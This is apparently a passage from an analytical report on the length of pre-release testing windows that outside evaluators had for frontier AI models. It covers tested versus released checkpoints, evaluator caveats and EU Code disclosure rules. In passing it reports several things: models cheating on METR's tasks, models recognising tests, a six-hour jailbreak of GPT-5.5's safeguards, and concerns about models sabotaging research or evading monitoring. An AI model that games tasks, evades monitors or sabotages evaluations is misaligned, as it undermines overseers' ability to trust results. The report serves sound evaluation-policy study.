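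Anthropic confirmed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, that it had paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and that these had resumed. It described the pause in its internal cyber evaluations as brief, but didn't say on which day either kind restarted. If "all cyber evaluations" on 23 July included the external ones, as the wording suggests, the external pause lasted at most 39 calendar days (27 working days), from 23 July to 30 August. The posts don't establish a minimum.

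Reuters reported that Anthropic had paused the external evaluations for "several weeks", but Anthropic's post uses that phrase for a different pause, in its use of higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks that models learn from during training. The external evaluations may also have been paused for several weeks, since Anthropic asked every organisation that tests these models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to new practices. But Anthropic didn't give that figure for them, and an analyst who subtracted "several weeks" from a testing window based on the Reuters story would be using the length of a pause in training.

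A pause in testing makes the access window longer than the active testing period. Suppose a cybersecurity evaluator had access to one of Anthropic's unreleased models from Monday 13 July to Friday 7 August 2026, and its report gives only those two dates. The window is 26 calendar days, or 20 working days, so it appears to match the EU code's benchmark. If the evaluator stopped on 23 July and never restarted, it tested for eight working days, from 13 to 22 July. If it paused for a single working day, it tested for 19. The report would be accurate in both cases, but the active testing period could be anywhere from eight to 19 working days.

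If a developer extends access to make up for a pause, the access window overstates the amount of testing even more. If this evaluator restarted on 31 August and worked until 15 September to complete its 20 working days, its access window would be 65 calendar days, or 47 working days, for the same amount of testing. Measured by access alone, this would look like one of the longest evaluations on record, although the evaluator lost 27 working days to the pause.

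The pause covered only cybersecurity tests. An evaluator testing the same model for biological risks, with the same access dates, might not have lost any time, so an analyst shouldn't subtract the pause from every access window that overlaps it. The record should give the access dates unchanged, note which tests stopped and when, and give the active testing period as a range if the restart date isn't known. The invented evaluator's record would read, "Access 13 July to 7 August 2026. External cyber tests stopped 23 July, restart date not disclosed. Active testing 8 to 19 working days."

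The new practices will probably affect windows after the pause as well. Anthropic now wants evaluators to have the model look for weaknesses in the test environment before any evaluation starts, ideally at length and under close supervision, and to confirm that each challenge has a solution. The search for weaknesses requires the model, so it takes up part of the access window. For cybersecurity evaluators working with Anthropic, the gap between first access and first test is therefore likely to be longer from August 2026 onwards, making the access date a less reliable guide to when testing began.

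After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI introduced stricter controls on its internal use of Astra and paused any work that didn't meet them until it did. The controls covered all use of the model with tools, which would include most cybersecurity tests, but OpenAI doesn't specify in the card which tests stopped or for how long. The 33 days available for its test on recent vulnerabilities may therefore include days when the test couldn't run.

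Some access that follows an incident isn't part of a testing window. In its July post, Anthropic reported that it was discussing an independent review with METR, which would get all the transcripts and some access to the models involved. If METR later publishes the date on which that access began, the date will mark the start of an investigation into past tests, not of METR's pre-release testing.

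## Was the version tested the version released?

Developers often keep training a model while evaluators test it, then release a later checkpoint. In those cases, even if the evaluator's start and end dates are firm, it tested the released version for only part of that time or not at all.

METR, for instance, had 11 days in total with two checkpoints of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but only eight with the one that became final. If METR discarded everything it ran before OpenAI warned of a bug, its usable testing of the final version lasted three days, from 12 to 14 November 2025.

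An analyst should therefore record a separate testing window for each checkpoint and another for the released version, even if that last entry is zero or "not disclosed". Sometimes the documents don't have enough detail to do this. According to the GPT-4o system card, as quoted by miclchen, OpenAI gave red-teamers "various snapshots" from different stages of training. They had about ten weeks of access before launch, but an analyst can't assign any particular part of that time to the released version.

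### What the wording commits a developer to

Developers and evaluators use a small set of phrases to describe the tested version. Each phrase bears on whether that version is identical to the released one and, separately, on whether the developer claims that the results carry over.

| Wording | Example | What it commits the developer to | Time on the released version |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Final checkpoint", "launched model" | METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol; OpenAI's last tests of GPT-4.5 | The versions are the same | All the time spent on that checkpoint |
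| "Representative launch checkpoint", "representative checkpoint of the final model" | CAISI, UK AISI and Apollo on GPT-5.5 | The results should carry over, but the versions may not be identical | Not disclosed |
| "Near-final, representative" | OpenAI's cyber tests of the August GPT-5.6 Sol | The versions differ, but the results should carry over | Zero |
| "Differ slightly from the deployed model" | SecureBio on GPT-5.5 | The versions differ by an unstated amount | Zero |
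| "Earlier checkpoint" | METR on GPT-4.5 | The versions differ, with no claim about the results | Zero |
| "A version of", "various snapshots" | US AISI and UK AISI on o1; red-teamers on GPT-4o | Nothing | Not disclosed |

"Differ slightly" is more useful for dating the tests than "representative", though it sounds less reassuring. A developer that writes "differ slightly" has admitted that the evaluator spent no time on the released model, whereas "representative" is only the developer's opinion that any difference doesn't matter and leaves open whether there is one.

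Words like "early" and "late" are even weaker evidence, because they depend on what the writer is comparing with. Anthropic described the Claude Sonnet 4.5 snapshots it sent to UK AISI and Apollo as late pre-deployment snapshots. miclchen's quotation of the sentence about UK AISI's access has "an early snapshot" in square brackets. Both descriptions can be true of a checkpoint from a week before launch, and neither shows whether Anthropic released it.

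The PDF of OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) warns that performance in production "may vary slightly" because of system updates, final parameters and other factors. The same sentence appears in the GPT-4.5 card. Since the warning applies to every result, it isn't evidence that any particular evaluator had a different version.

Most evaluators also have to rely on OpenAI's description of the version they tested, because they reach the model through OpenAI's servers and can't inspect it directly. SecureBio had several checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol and published results for one that "was stated to be the representative launch candidate", repeating OpenAI's description without vouching for it. METR's description of its version as the "final checkpoint" presumably also came from OpenAI, though OpenAI reviewed METR's post, which makes a mistake less likely.

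### GPT-4.5 and o1

METR began testing GPT-4.5 a week before its release on 27 February 2025 and spent all 7 days on what the system card calls "an earlier checkpoint" (OpenAI, 2025). That left no time to test another version before launch, so the record should show 7 days for the earlier checkpoint and zero for the released version.

METR estimated that GPT-4.5 could complete tasks that take people around 30 minutes with a 50% success rate, but it based this estimate on the earlier checkpoint. OpenAI also shared some of its internal results with METR, and METR's own quick experiments were consistent with them. But OpenAI doesn't specify which version produced those internal results, so they don't show that METR's estimate applies to the released model.

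OpenAI tested more versions in-house. It ran automated tests for dangerous capabilities throughout GPT-4.5's training and on early checkpoints, then "a final automated eval sweep on the launched model". OpenAI therefore did some testing of the released version, for an unknown length of time, but no testing of it by METR has been disclosed.

The o1 card caused more confusion because readers couldn't tell which results came from which version. The PDF of 5 December 2024 goes straight from the general warning to the results. In the web edition, OpenAI (2024) names two checkpoints, o1-near-final-checkpoint and o1-dec5-release. It tested the December release for disallowed content and for problems in written reasoning. It used the near-final checkpoint for its own tests of dangerous capabilities and for the outside red-teaming. The web edition has the same date as the PDF, but OpenAI probably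 added these names later, because a critic was still asking for this information a week after launch.

That critic, the blogger thezvi, objected in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that OpenAI had published a card for one model and released another. Readers had noticed that o1 often scored worse than o1-preview, the model it replaced. A poster known as Roon, who wrote on OpenAI's behalf as "we", explained that OpenAI had run some of the tests on an earlier checkpoint that didn't follow instructions as well. thezvi asked OpenAI on 11 December which results applied to the released model, and had received no substantive answer two days later.

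Without the list, thezvi guessed the tested version wrong twice, in opposite directions. The post attributes the disallowed-content results to the older checkpoint, but OpenAI's web edition assigns them to the December release. The post also presumes that METR had the final o1, but a METR researcher replied that METR had tested an earlier checkpoint, and neither the released o1 nor the more powerful o1 pro. The entry for METR should be "earlier checkpoint, length not disclosed; released version, zero".

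OpenAI "determined" that its earlier results still applied because the model had changed little. According to the OpenAI web edition, the later versions were better at following instructions and formats, but these improvements were "incremental" and the underlying base model was the same. The passage includes no comparison of the two checkpoints.

METR's tests require a model to use software tools over many steps, so following instructions and formats matters. METR classed about 70% of o1's failures as likely spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly, as thezvi reports from the system card. A version that followed formats better might have avoided some of them. The METR researcher cautioned that many wouldn't be easy to fix, so the effect may have been small. Measuring it would have required rerunning the tests on the released version.

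### GPT-5.5: six tests and no confirmed time on the released version

By GPT-5.5, in April 2026, OpenAI was describing which version most of its outside evaluators had tested. The following entries come from those descriptions in the system card.

| Evaluator and subject | Version tested | Time on the released version |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio, biology | Two checkpoints that "differ slightly" from the released model | Zero |
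| CAISI, biology and cyber | Representative launch checkpoint, and one with reduced refusals | Not disclosed |
| UK AISI, cyber capabilities | Representative launch checkpoint, and one with reduced refusals | Not disclosed |
| UK AISI, cyber safeguards | A version with a configuration fault | Final safeguards not verified |
| Apollo, sandbagging | Representative checkpoint of the final model | Not disclosed |
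| Irregular, cyber | Described only as GPT-5.5 | Not disclosed |

SecureBio's eight-day testing period has the clearest dates of any for GPT-5.5, but it covered two checkpoints. SecureBio ran its benchmarks only on the later one. Three of its scientists also spent about 22 hours in total talking to both. SecureBio doesn't say when it received the later checkpoint, so it may have had that version for anything up to eight days.

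OpenAI wrote in the card that SecureBio planned to rerun its evaluations on the released model and report any differences "as needed". SecureBio's report on the April tests has no results from a rerun, but there is a hint of one in its later post on GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio reports there that Sol scored 68% on World-Class Bio, a test of rare specialist knowledge, about nine percentage points above GPT-5.5. That puts GPT-5.5 at about 59%, whereas the April checkpoint had scored 53.2%, with a margin of 0.6 points.

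A rerun on the released model would explain the gap, but a change in scoring might explain part of it. The April checkpoint refused 4.9% of the questions. If SecureBio counted those as wrong in April and left them out later, scoring the April results by the later method would raise them to about 56%, closing roughly half the gap. SecureBio may also have changed the software around the model. The rerun should go into the record as "planned, possibly done, not confirmed".

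In April the checkpoint scored below two older OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 (56.2%) and GPT-5.4 (57.2%). A score of 59% would put GPT-5.5 above both. If the change of version caused the rise, a "slight" difference between checkpoints was enough to change the ranking. Whatever caused the rise, SecureBio had no time with the released version before launch, because OpenAI was still describing the rerun as a plan on release day.

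OpenAI surrounds GPT-5.5 with monitors that check requests and answers and can block them, and it can change these safeguards without changing the model. After six hours of expert work, UK AISI had an attack that got past the cyber safeguards on every malicious request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI couldn't check whether the final version worked because the one it received was misconfigured.

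OpenAI also reports that the final configuration blocked all the serious, verified cyber jailbreaks from its external red-teaming campaigns. It describes those campaigns separately from UK AISI's work, so this doesn't show that the final safeguards stopped UK AISI's attack. An analyst should record separate versions and testing windows for the model and its safeguards. UK AISI's window for the final safeguards contains no confirmed testing.

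OpenAI also released GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model with more computing power for each answer. The company generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro's, and tests Pro separately only where it thinks the extra power could change the risk. An outside evaluator's days with GPT-5.5 therefore shouldn't count as days with GPT-5.5 Pro.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: one name, two models

GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest case of an outside evaluator testing the released version, because METR lists "the final checkpoint" among what OpenAI provided. METR doesn't give its access dates, so the entry is "final checkpoint, length not disclosed". For GPT-5.5, SecureBio's dates are known, but the version it tested is not the one released.

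OpenAI also deliberately gave METR and SecureBio a version of Sol that differed from the released one, a "railfree", or helpful-only, model. In SecureBio's test on evading DNA suppliers' screening, the launch candidate refused outright, while the railfree version set a new high score. Testing only the launch candidate would have revealed very little about that ability. Time spent on a railfree version should have its own line in the record, but it should not be treated as wasted.

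On 6 August 2026 OpenAI released a different model in ChatGPT under the same name, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), Codex, its coding tool, and ChatGPT Work still use the earlier version. OpenAI calls the two versions "July" and "August" and states that the August model doesn't replace the July one. METR's final checkpoint dates from the June preview, so it can't be the August model.

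Using 6 August as Sol's release date, instead of the limited release on 26 June, would add 41 days to every access-to-release span and make METR's work appear to cover a version it never had. The OpenAI card for the update describes OpenAI's own tests and reports no outside evaluator's findings on the August model, so the entry for METR and SecureBio on August Sol should be "none disclosed".

OpenAI ran its own cyber tests of the August model on "near-final, representative checkpoints". It says it introduced no new training "designed to advance cyber capabilities" between those checkpoints and the launch. This is more specific than "representative" alone, because someone inside OpenAI could check it. But it doesn't rule out training for other purposes, which could have improved cyber scores as a side effect. If Roon's explanation is right, training o1 to follow instructions better was enough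 to improve its scores on unrelated tests.

OpenAI skipped some tests on the August model, so the testing window for those subjects was zero, even inside the company. It didn't repeat a test of whether the model can predict how well a modified virus shell packages its genetic material, because the other two tests in that group had already come out below their thresholds and a majority of the three decides the group's result. The July model had scored 0.529 on the skipped test, against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI also didn't run its tests of AI self-improvement, on the grounds that the two versions had similar abilities.

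### What version names and scores can show

The date in a model's name isn't necessarily the date the developer froze it. The name o1-dec5-release refers to the launch on 5 December 2024, but OpenAI published test results for the released model that same day, so it must have frozen the version earlier. Like the dates in Anthropic's version names, this name isn't enough to determine which checkpoint an evaluator had.

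A model name without a date can refer to several versions. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI says its scores for older models come from "the latest versions of those models" and may differ from the scores it published at launch. OpenAI doesn't list what changed or when, so a result for "GPT-5.4" from March and one from late April may describe different versions.

A changed score doesn't prove that the model changed, however. On PersonQA, a test of facts about people, the o1 card gives GPT-4o an accuracy of 0.50 and a hallucination rate of 0.30. The GPT-4.5 card, published less than three months later, gives GPT-4o 0.28 and 0.52, and describes the model as the "most recent public update". OpenAI probably copied the wrong column, rather than releasing an update that made GPT-4o much worse, because 0.28 and 0.52 are exactly the figures that the o1 card gives for GPT-4o mini, a smaller model.

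### Claude Mythos Preview: three dates for one result

METR assessed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview during a limited window in March 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos Preview hits 16hr eval window* (2026). Anthropic published the model's system card on 7 April. METR's result, a 50% time horizon of 16 hours, was public by 9 May, when Blockchain.News reported it.

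METR's test was publicly known before May. A summary of Anthropic's card, on a page titled *METR*, describes METR testing a "pre-release snapshot" for its ability to do AI research. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, another page on the same site, Anthropic began using an early version internally on 24 February, 42 days before the announcement. METR may have tested that version, but the summaries don't establish this.

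METR's test window closed by 31 March at the latest, a week before the announcement, so the 16 hours apply to the early version. On the available evidence, METR spent no time on the announced version before 7 April. METR published about a month after the announcement, so a reader who dated the test by its publication would naturally assume that METR had used the announced model.

The two versions also differed a great deal, at least in hacking ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, distinguishes them in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The "early" version came from an internal checkpoint. Anthropic gave the much stronger "April" version to the participants in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, on which the April version was about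 seven months ahead of the trend and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

Some benchmark results came from the early version, which was very close to GPT-5.5. Commentators who relied on them concluded that Mythos Preview was no great advance. Epoch AI writes that they "weren't necessarily wrong" but were talking about a different version. Its estimate for the April version ranges from three to 13 months ahead. Near-maximum scores on several older benchmarks also hid the difference between the models. The gap in cyber skills shows that an early checkpoint can be a poor guide to the model that follows a few weeks later, but not that the April version would have exceeded 16 hours on METR's software tasks.

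### Does the shortage of time justify testing early versions?

The usual argument for testing an early version is that waiting for the final one leaves less time. If METR had waited until OpenAI settled on the final Codex-Max checkpoint, on 11 November, it would have had four days before its preliminary report instead of 11. Evaluators can use the extra days on an older checkpoint to get their software working and to see which tests need changing.

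Roon came close to giving this reason for o1. In an exchange quoted by thezvi, someone asked why OpenAI hadn't tested the current version and revised the card. Roon replied that progress was so rapid that OpenAI had to write more of these cards, and added that the tests were meant to certify that a model isn't dangerous, not to show off its abilities. The second point works against OpenAI, because a test meant to rule out danger needs the strongest version of the model, and Roon had just said that the released o1 was better than the one tested.

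A better argument for early testing than the schedule is that the developer can still change the training if an evaluator finds a problem in an early checkpoint. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 system card, in its section on METR's work, includes the point that tests on a fully trained model give outsiders only limited assurances, and that testing during development may be important.

Both arguments support starting tests early, but neither supports stopping before the final version exists. A developer can give evaluators an early checkpoint and then have them repeat at least the automated tests on the final one, as OpenAI did in-house for GPT-4.5. Manual work, such as SecureBio's 22 hours of conversation, is harder to repeat. But UK AISI built its attack on GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours of expert work, and retrying an existing attack should take less time than inventing it.

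The argument from time also depends on a fixed release date, although the developer chooses that date. SecureBio's access to GPT-5.5 ended on 9 April, and OpenAI released the model 14 days later. SecureBio's benchmarks on the later checkpoint had taken at most eight days, so there might have been time to rerun them on the final version. OpenAI doesn't disclose when it froze that version. If it did so in the last day or two, finishing a rerun before launch would have required delaying the release.

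## What does an evaluator's remark about limited time establish?

When a developer keeps to its release date, outside evaluators have to fit their work into the time left, and some mention this in their reports. If nobody published the access dates, such a remark may be the only public evidence of how long testing lasted. These remarks fall into four kinds, some of which establish much more than others.

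| Kind of remark | Example | What it establishes about time |
|---|---|---|
| A stated duration | UK AISI tested Claude Opus 4.6 over "3 working days" | The length of the active testing period, but not its dates |
| A complaint without a figure | METR tested o3 "in a relatively short time" | METR thought the time was short, by a standard it didn't give |
| A statement that some tests weren't done | METR tried only simple software set-ups with o3 | Nothing directly, but the results may be too low |
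| A refusal to give a verdict | Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 | The work needed more time than Apollo had or would spend |

### Stated durations

METR wrote in its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet that "most of the work reported here was conducted in a single week", as miclchen quotes it. METR was describing its own work, so the week refers to active testing, not to how long it had access to the model. If "most" means more than half, and METR worked at a steady pace, the whole evaluation took less than two weeks of work, though METR could have spread the remainder over a much longer period.

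The week may also have come after the release, since the model came out in February 2025 and METR's report in April. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists its evaluations and labels the Claude 3.7 report "Partnership", so Anthropic was involved, but this doesn't settle when METR did the work. METR published its reports on o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the days those models came out, so any remark in them about time must concern work done before release.

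UK AISI was more exact about its testing of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February 2026. In a summary that Anthropic included in the system card, AISI wrote, "Testing took place over 3 working days." AISI spent those days checking whether an early snapshot would try to sabotage AI safety research. It specified working days, while it is unclear whether OpenAI's 15 days for o3 were working days or calendar days. AISI did not give the dates of its testing.

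AISI may have spent more than the three days on the model. According to Anthropic, AISI "later confirmed" that its conclusions appeared to hold for both its "primary testing snapshot" and the final model. AISI presumably ran at least a few tests on the final model to confirm that, and the three days may not include them. The entry would read: "UK AISI, early snapshot: 3 working days, dates not disclosed. Final model: later check, length not disclosed."

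### METR's remark about o3

METR complains that it had little time with o3. In the passage quoted in Briefly, it also acknowledges that it "only tested the model with simple agent scaffolds" and says it would expect higher scores with more effort.

METR's complaint about limited time with o3 proves little by itself, because METR doesn't explain what it was comparing that time with. It might have meant the time it had for earlier evaluations, the time it had asked for, or the time a thorough test needs. METR did publish a figure of three weeks, although OpenAI's figure is 15 days. A news story can quote the complaint and omit the number, so an analyst should check the evaluator's report before recording that no number was given.

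The admission about scaffolds is more useful. An agent scaffold is the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in many steps. A better scaffold can raise a model's scores, so METR's results for o3 are a lower limit on what the model could do.

METR doesn't attribute its simple scaffolds to a lack of time, though. An evaluator might choose them even with months available, since building custom software for each model makes the results harder to compare. UK AISI's blog post *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists this trade-off among the open questions in testing.

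Alongside its o3 results, METR stated that testing a model's abilities before release isn't enough to manage its risks. The Decoder quotes this statement with its opening words, "in general", which make it apply to pre-release tests of any length. Briefly's extract leaves those words out, so next to the remark about limited time, the statement looks like METR's verdict on a rushed test.

Some evaluators object to tying tests to release at all. Axios reports that Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, wrote on X that external deployment is "just no longer the important barrier for harm". He argues that a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, could already cause harm during training or internal tests. This objection applies to a pre-release window of any length, so it isn't evidence that a particular window was short.

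### Why Apollo gave no verdict on Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo's refusal to assess Claude Opus 4.6 was not a statement that its access was too short. Anthropic gave Apollo an early checkpoint on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another on Monday 26 January, then released the model on Thursday 5 February. The span from first access to release was 12 calendar days but only eight working days. Anthropic doesn't disclose when Apollo's access ended.

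Apollo found no serious misalignment in its preliminary tests, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Apollo therefore concluded that it couldn't learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. It expected these to take "a significant amount of time" to develop, and decided not to give a formal assessment.

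Apollo's stated reason is the time new experiments would have taken. It didn't say that Anthropic had given it too little access, that it had asked for more, or how many extra days would have been enough. Twenty business days would have been enough for experiments that needed three weeks, but far too short for ones that needed three months. Apollo co-wrote the summary with Anthropic, so the wording may be a compromise.

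In miclchen's compilation, the refusal looks more like a complaint about access. The quotation starts at the sentence about how long "these experiments" would have taken and omits the two sentences before it, which explain why Apollo needed the experiments. In a list of access times, a reader would naturally assume that a short window was the whole problem.

UK AISI had the same difficulty with Opus 4.6 but still reported its results. When shown one test conversation and one real one, the model identified the test 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Claude Opus 4.5. AISI listed this awareness among the limitations of its findings. An evaluator's refusal to report results therefore partly reflects how much uncertainty it will accept in what it publishes.

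The entry for Apollo would read: "Apollo had access to early checkpoints from 24 and 26 January 2026, and the end of access was not disclosed. It had at most 12 calendar days, or eight working days, before release. It made no formal assessment because developing further experiments would have taken significant time."

### Calendar time and effort

Even an exact duration is a poor measure of effort, because two evaluators with the same number of days can do very different amounts of testing. One reason is the shared, capped access that Axios described in July 2026.

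Suppose an evaluator plans 3,000 test runs and the developer allows 500 runs a day on each connection. With its own connection, the evaluator finishes in six days. If it shares the connection equally with three others, it gets 125 runs a day and needs 24 days. In a ten-day window it would complete 1,250 runs, about 42% of its plan. The evaluator could truthfully report a ten-day window in either case.

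A developer can also speed up testing. OpenAI gave Apollo high-throughput access for two of its three days with GPT-6 Astra, and Apollo may have done more in those two days than it could have in a week on a shared connection.

The amount of testing also depends on how many people worked on it, which UK AISI's summary for Opus 4.6 doesn't include. Over three working days, two people would have put in six person-days and ten people would have put in 30.

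Evaluators also save time by reusing tests. AISI's work on Opus 4.6 seems to have built on its earlier audits, since Anthropic calls it a "follow-up investigation" and AISI compared the model with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Apollo had decided that it needed new experiments. This difference probably explains better than the number of days why AISI could report findings after three working days while Apollo, with up to eight, gave no verdict.

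In its blog post, UK AISI gives typical times for three levels of testing:

| Level | Main work | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests | A few days, or 1 to 2 weeks with quality checks and reporting |
| Standard | Some manual work and expert probing | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes studies of how much a model helps people | Several weeks |

AISI called these levels a work in progress, and they may have changed since. Under this scheme, a worrying result at one level leads to testing at the next. A short test can therefore mean that the evaluator found nothing alarming rather than that it ran out of time.

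An evaluator can run out of money before it runs out of time. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request to build a harder cybersecurity benchmark from unpublished software flaws. A single such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. An evaluator that can't afford suitable tests wouldn't gain much from a longer testing window.

Developers' own testing can also be extensive but rushed. Anthropic described its safety evaluation of Opus 4.6 as the most comprehensive it had attempted, and one part involved roughly 1,000 automated investigations, run twenty at a time. Anthropic also disclosed that its staff had used Opus 4.6 to debug the testing software and analyse results "under time pressure". It acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence its own tests this way, but didn't consider the risk significant for Opus 4.6. A company has little reason to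 exaggerate how rushed its own tests were, so the remark about time pressure is good evidence of a tight schedule, although it doesn't establish how long the testing lasted.

A short effort can also find a serious problem. UK AISI needed six hours of expert work to defeat GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. OpenAI reported this as hours of work, so an analyst can't convert it into days of access. The six hours also presumably exclude the time the experts had already spent learning from attacks on other systems.

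Limited time matters much more when an evaluator finds nothing than when it finds something. AISI's successful attack proved that the safeguards could fail, however short the test was. If the experts had failed, they would have shown only that the safeguards could withstand six hours of their work. AISI's finding of no research sabotage by Opus 4.6 in three working days is this weaker kind of result. AISI warned that the model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or wait until it was confident that nobody would catch it.

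### Reasons to understate or overstate the problem

Evaluators depend on companies' goodwill, which gives them a reason to play down a shortage of time. Lawrence Chan told Axios that short testing windows and limited access both feel "downstream of this problem". An evaluator that complains might get less access to the next model. Developers also often review the text before publication. A published complaint therefore deserves some weight, but readers can infer almost nothing from the absence of one.

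But evaluators do sometimes criticise companies openly. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support the conclusion that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research. Anthropic also gave METR access to Claude Opus 5.5 before releasing it in September 2026, so evaluators don't necessarily lose access when they criticise a company openly. It may still be easier to criticise a company's argument than the access it provides.

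Evaluators also have reasons to emphasise how little time they had, because it supports their requests for more access and protects them if they miss something. Other caveats are routine. In their joint report on o1, for example, US AISI and UK AISI each included a section on opportunities for further work on their software and AI development tests. Such sections are common in technical reports and aren't a sign that the testing was rushed.

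The most reliable way to interpret a caveat is to look for the cause the evaluator gives. METR, for example, estimated the length of task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time at about 11 hours when it counted attempts to cheat as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust, and it attributes the uncertainty to the cheating. More time might have let METR close the loopholes and rerun the tests, but it doesn't say that it ran out of time.

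METR's other caveat about Sol concerns the type of access evaluators have. METR warns that a future model might learn to evade a company's monitoring, and that ordinary pre-release testing can't rule this out because evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems. More testing time with the same access wouldn't solve that.

Only one of the limitations that UK AISI listed for Opus 4.6, the small number of sabotage scenarios, looks like something a few more days would have fixed, and AISI didn't attribute it to a lack of time. An analyst who concluded from the three working days and the list of limitations that AISI had too little time would be adding a claim that AISI didn't make.

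### Caveats since August 2026

METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 "over a period of 10 business days" and published its summary on 22 September, the day of the release. If its access ended by 21 September, it began on 8 September at the latest. Ten business days is half of the 20 in the EU code. METR calls the evaluation "preliminary", but where it sets out the evaluation's scope, it doesn't give limited time as the reason. The word could equally refer to the number of tasks, since METR used only five to test the model's capabilities.

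METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. A developer has less reason to object to a plain number than to a complaint, so a number is more likely to stay in the text after this kind of review. The ten-day figure is therefore more useful evidence than any adjective in the summary.

METR also says it wasn't trying to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and that it didn't assess the model's alignment. In the executive summary of the Opus 5.5 system card, Anthropic concludes that the model is far from replacing its researchers and adds that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". This is compatible with METR's caveats but omits them. Diario TI's *Anthropic presenta Claude Opus 5.5*, a short news story in Spanish, includes the ten working days, Anthropic's chance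 to review the text and the limited scope. An analyst should take caveats from the evaluator's own text, because even an accurate summary can leave them out.

Caveats can also concern what an evaluator is free to publish. On 5 November 2026 METR released its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, although METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

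The assessment covered a model already on sale, so it adds no pre-release testing window to the record. But Anthropic described the redactions as aimed at confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The date an evaluator first got access to such a model would hardly fit that description.

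## What must be disclosed about testing time, and what is left out?

None of the main rules on frontier AI requires a developer to publish the dates when an outside evaluator had access to a model. Some set expectations for how much time evaluators should get, but a developer can meet those without telling the public how much time it gave.

### The EU code's 20 business days

The 20-business-day benchmark comes from the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Signing the Code is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can also show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission could begin enforcing the Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed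 only the safety and security chapter.

Under Appendix 3.4, signatories must give evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The time needed depends on the risk and on how new the test method is. The appendix gives 20 days only as an example: "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" and methods. A developer that gave an evaluator 12 days could therefore argue that the tests already existed and needed little preparation. Charnock and colleagues describe the figure accurately in one passage, but in another they write that the Code "requires" at least 20 business days for most evaluations, which is stronger than the text.

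The appendix applies to the developer's own teams, and Appendix 3.5 extends it to outside evaluators. The same benchmark therefore covers in-house testing, for which developers almost never give dates.

The Code doesn't specify when the 20 days start. Since they cover design and analysis, some could fall before the evaluator gets the model or after it loses access. Heron's evaluator had an active testing period of only eight working days. But if it began adapting its tests on 9 February, the day it signed its agreement, it had 25 working days by the time it finished on 13 March.

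An access window shorter than 20 business days therefore doesn't prove that a developer fell short of the benchmark. METR's ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 would fit the benchmark if METR had ten more to prepare or to analyse its results. But evaluators can't run tests, or debug them properly, without the model. Apollo's three days with GPT-6 Astra would fit the benchmark only if nearly all of the work could happen without access.

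Whether METR's evaluation of GPT-5 met the benchmark also depends on which span is used. OpenAI released the model 20 working days after METR first got access, but METR shared its preliminary results on 1 August 2025, the seventeenth working day.

### When the Code requires no outside evaluation

Signatories can skip outside evaluation altogether in two situations. One is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model that has already been through the full process, or that was on the market before the Code. The new model must then meet three conditions:

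- The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause large-scale harm.
- It scores no higher than the earlier model on simple benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless increases.
- The developer knows of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

An update such as the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol might qualify, and if so, the lack of an outside evaluation would not break any rule.

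The other situation is when a developer searches early for qualified evaluators and can't find any. The Code's example of an early search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The Code also uses that number for testing time, so an analyst who finds "20 business days" in a compliance document should check whether it refers to testing or recruitment.

The Code doesn't entitle any particular evaluator to access. If another qualified organisation tested Claude Mythos 5.1 for the relevant risks, Anthropic could decline to give the model to UK AISI and still follow Appendix 3.5.

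### What signatories must disclose, and to whom

Signatories make most of their disclosures to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They send it a Model Report for each model. Under Measure 7.3, in the copy of the Code on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the report must describe the "access and other resources" given to internal teams and outside evaluators. The measure doesn't mention time, but Appendix 3.5 counts it as a resource, listing "access, information, time, and other resources", so the AI Office should probably learn how long evaluators had. The report could give only the length of testing, since the measure doesn't require dates.

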